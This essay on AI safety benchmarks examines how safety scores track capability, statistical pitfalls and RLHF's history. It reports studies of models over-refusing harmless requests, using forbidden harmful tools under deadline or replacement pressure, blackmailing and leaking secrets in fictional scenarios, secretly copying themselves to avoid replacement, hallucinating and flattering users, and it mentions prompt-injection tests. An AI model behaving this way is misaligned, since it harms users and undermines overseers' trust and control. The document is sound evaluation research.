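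A model can also mislead people by guessing when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Grok 4 about 39. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Larger models were more accurate, but they did not consistently hallucinate less.

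As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that declines every question does well on hallucination rate, as it would on a simple refusal test. The leaderboard's main index therefore subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which makes the score depend on accuracy again, much as the Brier score does. If two models each guess wrongly on half of the questions they can't answer, the one with 40% accuracy gets an index of 10 and the one with 70% gets 55.

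Other recent tests also find that a model's general skill does not reliably predict its honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government work in Dutch, found a weak tendency for more factual models to be more honest. But GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) tests how models handle real scientific requests. Its judges found overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 differed by only 0.16 points in overall quality, but their overclaiming rates were 9.7% and 32.6%, respectively.

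Such comparisons need a capability test on which the models score differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports honesty scores from 0.31 to 0.81 for 14 models. As a capability check, the models were asked to state facts from a document in front of them, and they answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes but came twelfth in honesty. The researchers drew no conclusion from the correlation because the errors were few and hard to distinguish from chance, and they accept that scores on a harder test might correlate with honesty. Their results rule out simple reading ability as the explanation for the differences in honesty, but not general capability.

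#### Sycophancy

In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic. The newer evidence is mixed, probably because the tests require different skills. *BrokenMath* (2025) gives models false mathematical statements to prove. Among 11 models, those better at mathematics tended to be less sycophantic (correlation −0.68), but a model can object to a false theorem only if it can tell that the theorem is false. In medicine, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family were much less sycophantic, while the trend in the Llama 3 family was less clear.

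Personal decisions often have no correct answer for a capable model to find. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies by counting the considerations they offered for and against a user's view, and every model offered more for than against. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the researchers found no significant trend after 2024. Capability rose strongly with release date in the same period, so whatever made models more capable does not seem to have reduced this form of sycophancy. A company that reported only its results on false theorems could present improvement in mathematics as progress against sycophancy in general.

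#### What models do under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench* to measure whether a model will refuse to do something harmful when doing so would finish a job, which is different from whether it will refuse to answer a question about weapons. Their 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system trying to copy itself or gain resources). To give every model the means to act, each scenario provides two simulated tools that could complete the agent's task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the consequences of using it.

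The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it avoids the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The researchers ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's PropensityScore is the share of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

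The average score for 12 models was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%. Lack of knowledge can't explain these scores, because when the researchers asked the models directly, they recognised in over 99% of cases that the rules forbade the tool. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

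Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' LMArena ratings and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety. Pearson's correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whereas Spearman's uses only ranks. With 12 models, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be moderate in either direction. The study is better evidence that capable models can differ greatly in propensity than that capability and propensity are unrelated.

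Scores also still depend partly on skill. An agent has to gather information with other tools before it can call the safe tool, while the harmful one needs no information. A weak agent might therefore choose the harmful tool partly because it is easier to use. Still, a model can't raise its score just by knowing more chemistry, so the benchmark is much harder to use for safetywashing than GPQA.

Newer tests do not necessarily separate safety from capability better than older ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that some agent-safety scores still track general knowledge, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

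### How safetywashing happens

Companies and researchers can safetywash without intending to mislead anyone. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the assumption that two tests measure different things because they have different names. If one test is called "truthfulness" and another "knowledge", a research team may sincerely believe it has made progress on both, even if the tests measure the same thing.

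Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons why the mistake persists. Readers tend to regard work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers as safety research, even when the same paper from other people would look like capability research. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators want to look responsible, and a rising safety score helps them do so. Academics applying for grants have a reason to describe their work in the funder's preferred terms. These explanations are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't measure how often each applies.

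One possible remedy is for researchers to agree to report TruthfulQA scores only when comparing methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last. Early research on how well image models handle blur, noise and other damage to images used measures that accounted for general accuracy, but later research used measures that did not. Some fields, including anomaly detection, have kept their rules. Ren and colleagues expect researchers to be more tempted to break such rules when a benchmark becomes popular and using a more capable model is the easiest way to improve the score.

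They would rather build the control into the benchmark, as in the root-mean-square calibration error and, later, MASK. For people who create or use benchmarks, they recommend the following:

- Anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- Designers should look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability.
- Developers should claim a safety improvement only when they have made differential progress, and should not use highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of it.
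- Researchers should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

The last recommendation may be the easiest to neglect. Early language models did worse on TruthfulQA as they grew, because they repeated popular misconceptions more fluently. Larger models later reversed the trend. A correlation reported in the original paper could therefore have misled readers about models released only a few years later.

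### Whether to leave a problem to scaling

Ren and colleagues also use the correlations to advise safety researchers on what to study. They start from Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power tend to lose out to methods that can use more. They argue that if a benchmark captures a safety property and correlates highly with capability, larger models will probably improve on it anyway. Safety researchers may then do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse.

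Research that follows this advice can raise a benchmark's correlation with capability. Suppose jailbreak resistance has no correlation with capability, and someone invents a training method that works better on larger models. Once every developer uses it, more capable models resist jailbreaks better and the correlation rises to 80%. The benchmark is now easier to misuse for safetywashing, but the inventor has achieved what safety research should. Ren and colleagues would count this as a success and move researchers to other problems.

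The main reply is that a property can improve with scale and still improve too slowly. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be 100% whether failures fall from 50% to 1% or from 50% to 49%. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 8% of difficult situations and that the rate halves every year. An operator wants a rate of 0.01% before letting it run a power station unsupervised. This 800-fold reduction would take almost ten years. If the operator hands over control after three years, the rate will be 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Safety research that achieved the same improvement several years sooner would be valuable even though scaling would eventually have produced it.

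Measurements give some support to this worry. Despite the favourable trend, GPT-5, the strongest model in *BrokenMath*, offered proofs of false statements in 28.5% of cases. Hendrycks projects a more extreme case for anomaly detection, where even perfect accuracy would leave the problem far from solved.

The trend may also depend on the work of researchers who would move to other problems if they followed the advice. Companies that spend the most on training can usually afford the most safety work too, so benchmark scores may rise with compute partly because of that work. If researchers stopped doing it, the next generation of models might improve less than the correlation suggests.

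Ren and colleagues' advice is therefore a good starting point for choosing between research topics, but before dropping a topic because it correlates with capability, a funder also needs to know how fast the failure rate is falling, how low it has to be, and when people will start to rely on the system. If the projected rate will be low enough by then, the money is probably better spent elsewhere. If it will still be a hundred times too high, the problem needs safety research whatever its correlation with capability.

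## What a correlation between safety and capability cannot show

A capabilities correlation describes one group of models, tested and scored in one way. It can't show why the more capable models did better or worse. It may also change a lot when researchers add a few models or score the same answers differently. Even a stable correlation can't show what the safety test measures.

### Newer models have usually had more safety training

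Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so safety scores can rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing to them. Release date is a confounder here, a third factor related to both measurements.

Suppose a company has released eight models and trained only the last four to refuse harmful requests. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Refusal training | Capability score | Harmful requests refused |
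|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 30 | 42% |
| B | No | 35 | 48% |
| C | No | 40 | 40% |
| D | No | 45 | 45% |
| E | Yes | 60 | 82% |
| F | Yes | 65 | 88% |
| G | Yes | 70 | 80% |
| H | Yes | 75 | 85% |

Across all eight models, the squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76 (76% in the notation of Ren and colleagues). Within each group of four, the squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is zero. A larger model without refusal training might refuse no more often than model A, though someone who saw only the 0.76 might expect larger models to learn to refuse on their own.

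Safety training can also reverse a correlation. More capable models have looked less safe on tests of hazardous knowledge. If developers start removing that knowledge from their best models, the correlation could turn positive even with the same questions. Refusals already make these tests harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, one such test. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model's score is poor evidence of what it knows. A benchmark's designer could even lower its correlation on purpose by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

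Comparing models from the same developer removes some confounding. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this for six developers with at least four models each. The researchers measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They measured safety by how often a model avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and by how well it resisted three kinds of jailbreak.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
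|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

Each figure is unreliable because it rests on so few models, but together they give no sign that capability has the same effect everywhere. Models with similar capability scores also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, compared with 70% for xAI's Grok-4.3 and 19% for DeepSeek-V3. Developers' training choices are a likely reason, although the capability scores, which come from two tests of knowledge, may miss differences in how well the models plan and act.

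The best remedy is still to compare the same model with and without the safety training. When that is impossible, researchers can group models trained in similar ways and calculate the correlation within each group. Each group then contains fewer models, and small groups often produce large correlations by chance.

### Correlations from a handful of models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports an early correlation between two agent-safety benchmarks that nearly disappeared when more models were included. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell from records of an agent's actions whether they were unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a set of harmful multi-step tasks an agent completes. Across seven models, correctly identifying harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more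 willing to cause harm. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. That is about what chance would produce. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), and about 95% of results lie within two standard deviations:

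| Models | Standard deviation | Approximate range due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.41 | −0.82 to 0.82 |
| 18 | 0.24 | −0.49 to 0.49 |
| 26 | 0.20 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 53 | 0.14 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

The correlation of −0.64 was therefore never strong evidence of a trade-off. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so the correlations they call low, those below 40%, are also hard to distinguish from zero. Small correlations are uncertain too. With 18 models, a measured correlation of +0.02 is consistent with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction.

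Almost no correlation across only five models would be convincing. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those rankings have a correlation of 0.9 or more with a given ranking: the ranking itself and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation that high 4.2% of the time (5/120). *IatroBench* (2026), a study of medical information that models leave out, predicted that models with more intensive safety training would show a larger gap between what they told physicians and what they told patients. It could use only five models and found a correlation of 0.10, which neither supports nor refutes the prediction.

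The number of models also overstates the evidence, because models from one developer often share data and training methods. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Readers can therefore judge such a result better if they know the number of developers as well as the number of models, and have a confidence interval calculated by resampling whole developers.

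Testing the result on new models is better still. The same researchers first found that more capable models were more prone to blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety across 21 models. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models they added later, and −0.16 across all 40. Before testing the last 13, they predicted that the combined figure would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The figure did fall in that range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22. The early result now looks exaggerated, though the new data don't rule it out.

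Many benchmark papers give readers no way to judge such uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation.

### When always answering "unsafe" beats real models

Even with plenty of models, a poor scoring rule can reward something other than safety. R-Judge's official score, called F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

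F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, written π, so

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

The audit used a version of R-Judge with 571 records, of which 301 were unsafe, so the unsafe share π was 0.527. A program that labels every record unsafe would therefore have an F1 of 1.054 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, but its F1 was only 0.702. The program's score would rise with the share of unsafe records, reaching 0.947 if 90% were unsafe.

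Balanced accuracy solves this problem by averaging the share of unsafe records labeled unsafe and the share of harmless records labeled harmless. The program that labels every record unsafe scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and o3-mini scores 0.76.

The choice of score also changes the correlation with capability. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records labelled safe. A benchmark designer who wanted a low correlation could report specificity alone. However, a program that always answered "safe" would score perfectly on specificity, so the low correlation would not be evidence that the test measured the ability to recognise danger.

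Unusable answers raise a similar problem. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable answer in only 116 of 300 tests, and it resisted the attack in 37 of those 116. Its safety score is 32% if the researchers ignore the unusable answers, 12% if they count them as successful attacks, and 74% if they count them as safe. Since weaker models in the audit tended to give more unusable answers, this choice can affect the correlation with capability as well as the score.

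Many benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers, which adds another source of variation. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks of harmful requests and scored the answers to each one's prompts with the scoring methods of all five. For the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share of answers that counted as unsafe was:

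| Scoring method | Answers counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The answers were identical in every row. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any reply that attempts an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts only replies with specific harmful details. For 8 of the 13 models in the study, changing the scoring method moved the model's score more than changing the prompts did. Some of the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every method, but many in the middle did not, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. A company comparing two mid-ranked models should therefore score their answers by at least two methods before it calls one safer.

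### Tests with the same name

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures what its name suggests. Two tests of the same property should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, two honesty tests with different questions and scoring should rank models in a similar order, and each should match the other better than it matches a mathematics test. A capabilities correlation addresses only part of discriminant validity. It provides no evidence about whether a safety test agrees with other tests of the same property.

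*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, using four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended too much on answer format. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 and compared the correlations for pairs with the same concept to those for pairs with different concepts.

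They also looked at individual questions. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them in two ways, once assuming that each model has a single ability and once assuming that it has a separate ability for each benchmark. If one ability predicts the hidden answers about as well as two, the benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

Tests of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with each other. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that between tests of the same capability concept, and many correlations were near or below zero for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with tests of other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

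Refusal and over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, were more clearly distinct. Estimating a separate ability for each predicted the hidden answers much better than estimating a single one. Their average correlation was −0.42 when higher scores meant better behaviour on both, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that reports only how often its model refuses harmful requests therefore leaves out a likely drawback.

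#### Bias and reasoning in BBQ

BBQ accuracy is the clearest case of a test that may not measure what its name suggests. One of its ambiguous questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't show which. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning tests were stronger than its correlations with other bias tests by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. By the same calculation, OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than any capability label.

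This matters because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. When the researchers separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024, BBQ accuracy was still more closely correlated with reasoning in both groups, and seven of the study's eight other main results also held.

#### Format and concept

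Scores on two tests may also correlate because the tests share a format. Researchers compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and used shared concept and shared format to predict how strongly each pair would correlate. Format had about twice the effect of concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation. However, a language model graded nearly all the refusal tests and none of the others, so it is hard to separate the effects of format and concept. The one multiple-choice refusal test is clearer evidence for the effect of format, because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the other refusal tests.

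*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) kept the questions the same but changed their format. Safety scores were about 5 points higher on BBQ and about 20 points higher on a sycophancy test when the questions were open-ended rather than multiple-choice. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole testing procedure rather than a change in the models.

#### Concepts with several parts

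Weak agreement between two safety tests doesn't prove that either is bad. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs that need not rise and fall together, and safety concepts may be similar. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks agreed well about which models helped with fraud (0.84) but poorly about privacy (0.29). Fraud is fairly concrete, whereas some methods of scoring privacy penalize any explanation of how cameras can collect personal information and others penalize only usable instructions. Both definitions are reasonable, but a model can do well by one and badly by the other.

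A single score can mislead when it combines several properties under one name. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the HarmBench results of 81 models. A single tendency to refuse harmful requests predicted the models' withheld results less well than separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright results differed most from the others, probably because they depend on what a model has memorised. A developer could therefore raise the total by training on less copyrighted text, without making the model any more likely to refuse to help build a bomb. Reporting the parts separately would avoid this problem.

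### Why a low correlation proves less than a high one

A high correlation with capability is a good reason to doubt that a rising safety score shows separate progress, but it does not prove that the test fails to measure safety. In the invented example of eight models, the test correctly detected the effect of refusal training even though the correlation was 0.76.

A low correlation can't provide the opposite reassurance, because many useless tests would have one. Safety scores assigned by rolling dice would have no correlation with capability on average. A partly random test can hide a strong relationship in the same way. A standard approximation is

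observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of safety test × reliability of capability test),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the capability test is perfectly reliable and the safety test has a reliability of 0.25. The observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the point below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. Replacing a careful test with a careless one can thus make a benchmark look more independent of capability.

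Researchers can check whether random variation between questions affects a benchmark's ranking of models by splitting the questions into random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. The two halves agreed closely for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so this variation probably doesn't explain why the three benchmarks rank models differently. A combined score may be much less reliable. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that nobody should base a decision to release a model on it.

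A test can also be reliable and independent of capability but measure the wrong behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, consider tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. For example, a test might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at that company would instead learn this from an email, among unrelated messages and documents, and could start copying files without being asked about it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer is unlikely to predict what it would do as an agent, though they call their evidence preliminary.

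A model's score on a safety benchmark can depend on the software around the model. Gringras compared direct answers with those from a system that splits each question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the results. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower in this system and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The scores changed partly because the system often removed the multiple-choice options. A buyer who plans to use a model as an agent should test it in that form, even if the original benchmark has a low correlation with capability.

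### What a report of a safety score should contain

Benchmark papers often leave out what a reader would need to make these checks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 34% specified the risks they did not cover. A trustworthy report of a safety score contains:

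- The property the test is meant to measure, the risks it leaves out, and evidence that it agrees with a test of the same property in a different format.
- The prompts, the scoring rules, the exact version of any model used as a judge, and the treatment of unusable answers.
- Both kinds of error, such as harmful requests accepted and harmless requests refused, along with the score a program would get by always giving the same answer.
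- The correlation with capability, the number of models and developers behind it, an interval, and the result for models trained in similar ways.
- For a claim that a method improved safety, the scores of the same model with and without it.
- For a claim about an agent, results from tests in which it could take the actions in question.

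## Estimating whether safety research will speed up capability

A safety method can pass every test when it is published and still speed up AI later if other people use it for something else. The X-ray method from the earlier example, in which a program learns from pictures of hands and knees, probably wouldn't do this. Hospital suppliers would use it to catch unfamiliar scans, but a company building a general-purpose model would have little use for it. A method that teaches language models to follow instructions is more likely to speed up AI, because every company that sells such a model would want it.

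Researchers have to estimate how much safety research will speed up capability. They can't measure it by comparing models, because it depends on what people do after publication and what would have happened without the work. The best-documented case is preference training (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and which then helped to produce ChatGPT.

### A rough calculation

An estimate needs answers to four questions:

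- Who would use the result, and for what?
- How much faster would their work go?
- How soon would someone else have found the same thing?
- How much attention and money would the result attract?

Suppose a team publishes a training technique that makes AI progress 2% faster, and that another team would have found it a year later. During that year the field makes 1.02 years of progress. After that, the technique would have been available anyway, so the gap stops growing. The team has brought later AI systems forward by 0.02 years, or about a week. In general,

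acceleration = lead over the next discoverer × increase in the rate of progress.

| Lead over the next discoverer | Increase in the rate of progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | about 1 day |
| 12 months | 2% | about 1 week |
| 24 months | 10% | about 10 weeks |

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the fourth question. If a result persuades investors that AI is about to become profitable, their money can keep speeding up research long after other teams would have found the result themselves.

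The team's lead over other researchers also limits how much safety benefit it can claim. If someone else would have found the technique within a year, the team's work made that protection available at most a year earlier.

### Why safety researchers developed preference training

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains why he worked on preference training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of a complicated action, and because a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to resist correction.

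Researchers already had ideas for dealing with the first problem. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. In iterated amplification, AI assistants help a person judge questions that would be too hard for the person alone, and the next model learns from the result. Both methods require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical for mundane reasons, so the deeper difficulties didn't interest them. He hoped a working version would get people started on the fixes.

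The early results were far from a product. In 2017 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Christiano's colleagues then turned to language models and finished a first project in 2019. Christiano thought a follow-up on summarising text was ready for production. Some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT in 2022.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

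OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that continued text fluently but often failed to follow instructions. It first fine-tuned the model on good answers that contractors had written. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

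Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Preference training also took little computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement-learning stage took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The method would have done well on the test with a fixed model. On tasks that required relying on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. Its scores on some standard academic tests fell slightly, and the developers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some text of the kind used in GPT-3's original training. Truthfulness had therefore improved without a gain in general capability as those tests measure it. But the model had also become much more useful to ordinary customers, which no academic test measured.

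OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, reports in *What just happened?* (2026) that ChatGPT drew ideas and techniques from InstructGPT and much of its code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. A researcher on the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Some researchers had joined WebGPT for safety reasons, because they thought a model able to look things up would be more honest.

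### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano argues that preference training made powerful AI arrive only slightly sooner, because developers could get nearly as much from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and from cruder fixes. Preference training would matter more as models improved, but by then others would have had strong reasons to invent it. He also argues that safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed up AI, so they should account for only a small part of progress. He guesses that his work on preference training and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while it lasted, and made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The formula above gives a similar answer, since three years at 0.3% is about three days.

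He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI progress by keeping AI bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published the post, replied that most of ChatGPT's success came from preference training. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this figure unreasonable, but the two had been defining investment differently. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

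They still disagreed about how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka 8 to 16. Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into general AI than most investment did, and that a race between Google and Microsoft might have much larger effects. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited preference training with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks.

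That share depends on how good ChatGPT would have been with supervised fine-tuning alone, and there are three pieces of evidence:

- **Two versions of GPT-3.5.** OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-002 and reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data, and text-davinci-002 had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highest, so people's preferences had shaped both models.
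- **InstructGPT.** Ngo reads the results as showing that the small model beat even a 175-billion-parameter model that had received supervised fine-tuning. That would mean reinforcement learning added a great deal. Beth Barnes, a researcher who works on AI evaluation, noted that OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, which probably exaggerates its advantage. Ngo later accepted that allowing for this could reduce the hundredfold difference a long way.
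- **Bing's chatbot.** In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was hostile to some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Habryka concluded that a chatbot without it was not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without such training did not.

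One commenter suggested an explanation that fits all three. The two methods may be about equally good at producing good answers, while reinforcement learning is better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about bad answers, so a modest difference in average quality could matter a lot commercially.

Christiano also argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have built it, or something equally good, without his work. Habryka answered that the team's leader cared about safety too and might have agreed not to build it. Habryka would have found the argument more convincing if a company with no connection to Christiano's circle had developed preference training on its own.

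Another critic pointed out that if others would have done the work anyway, it can be credited with neither its benefits nor its harms. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but the same reasoning has to apply to both benefits and harms. If supervised fine-tuning could have produced nearly the same product, it could probably also have provided much of the same safety benefit.

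### Whether later safety work needed it

Christiano thinks researchers have to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Few people will work on a predicted failure of preference training if nobody has tried preference training. Building it shows which predicted failures happen. Debate and similar proposals also use the same technical components. He also worries that if safety researchers avoided anything useful, they would have little practical experience when they needed to implement a solution.

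Some people feared that preference training would hide bad behaviour without removing it. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without preference training. They can also train a model with deliberately weak raters and have stronger raters look for what the weak ones missed.

The best evidence against this part of his defence comes from Christiano himself. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work failed on GPT-3. He concedes that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop preference training and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models, and he calls this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. Ngo goes further, writing that, to a first approximation, the promised next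 step never came. In his account, Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI models.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends starting with ordinary preference training. If debate seemed to work, researchers would need to compare it with this simpler method to know whether the arguments had helped or the model had just benefited from human ratings. This is a good reason to run experiments like those of 2017 to 2020, but researchers can run them without turning the method into a product.

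### Whether delay stores up a faster jump

Christiano also argues that avoiding preference training would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that people can later exploit all at once. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then increased spending more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. Christiano would prefer the first AI systems that transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies already spending that much have less room for a sudden increase. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he wants that period to last.

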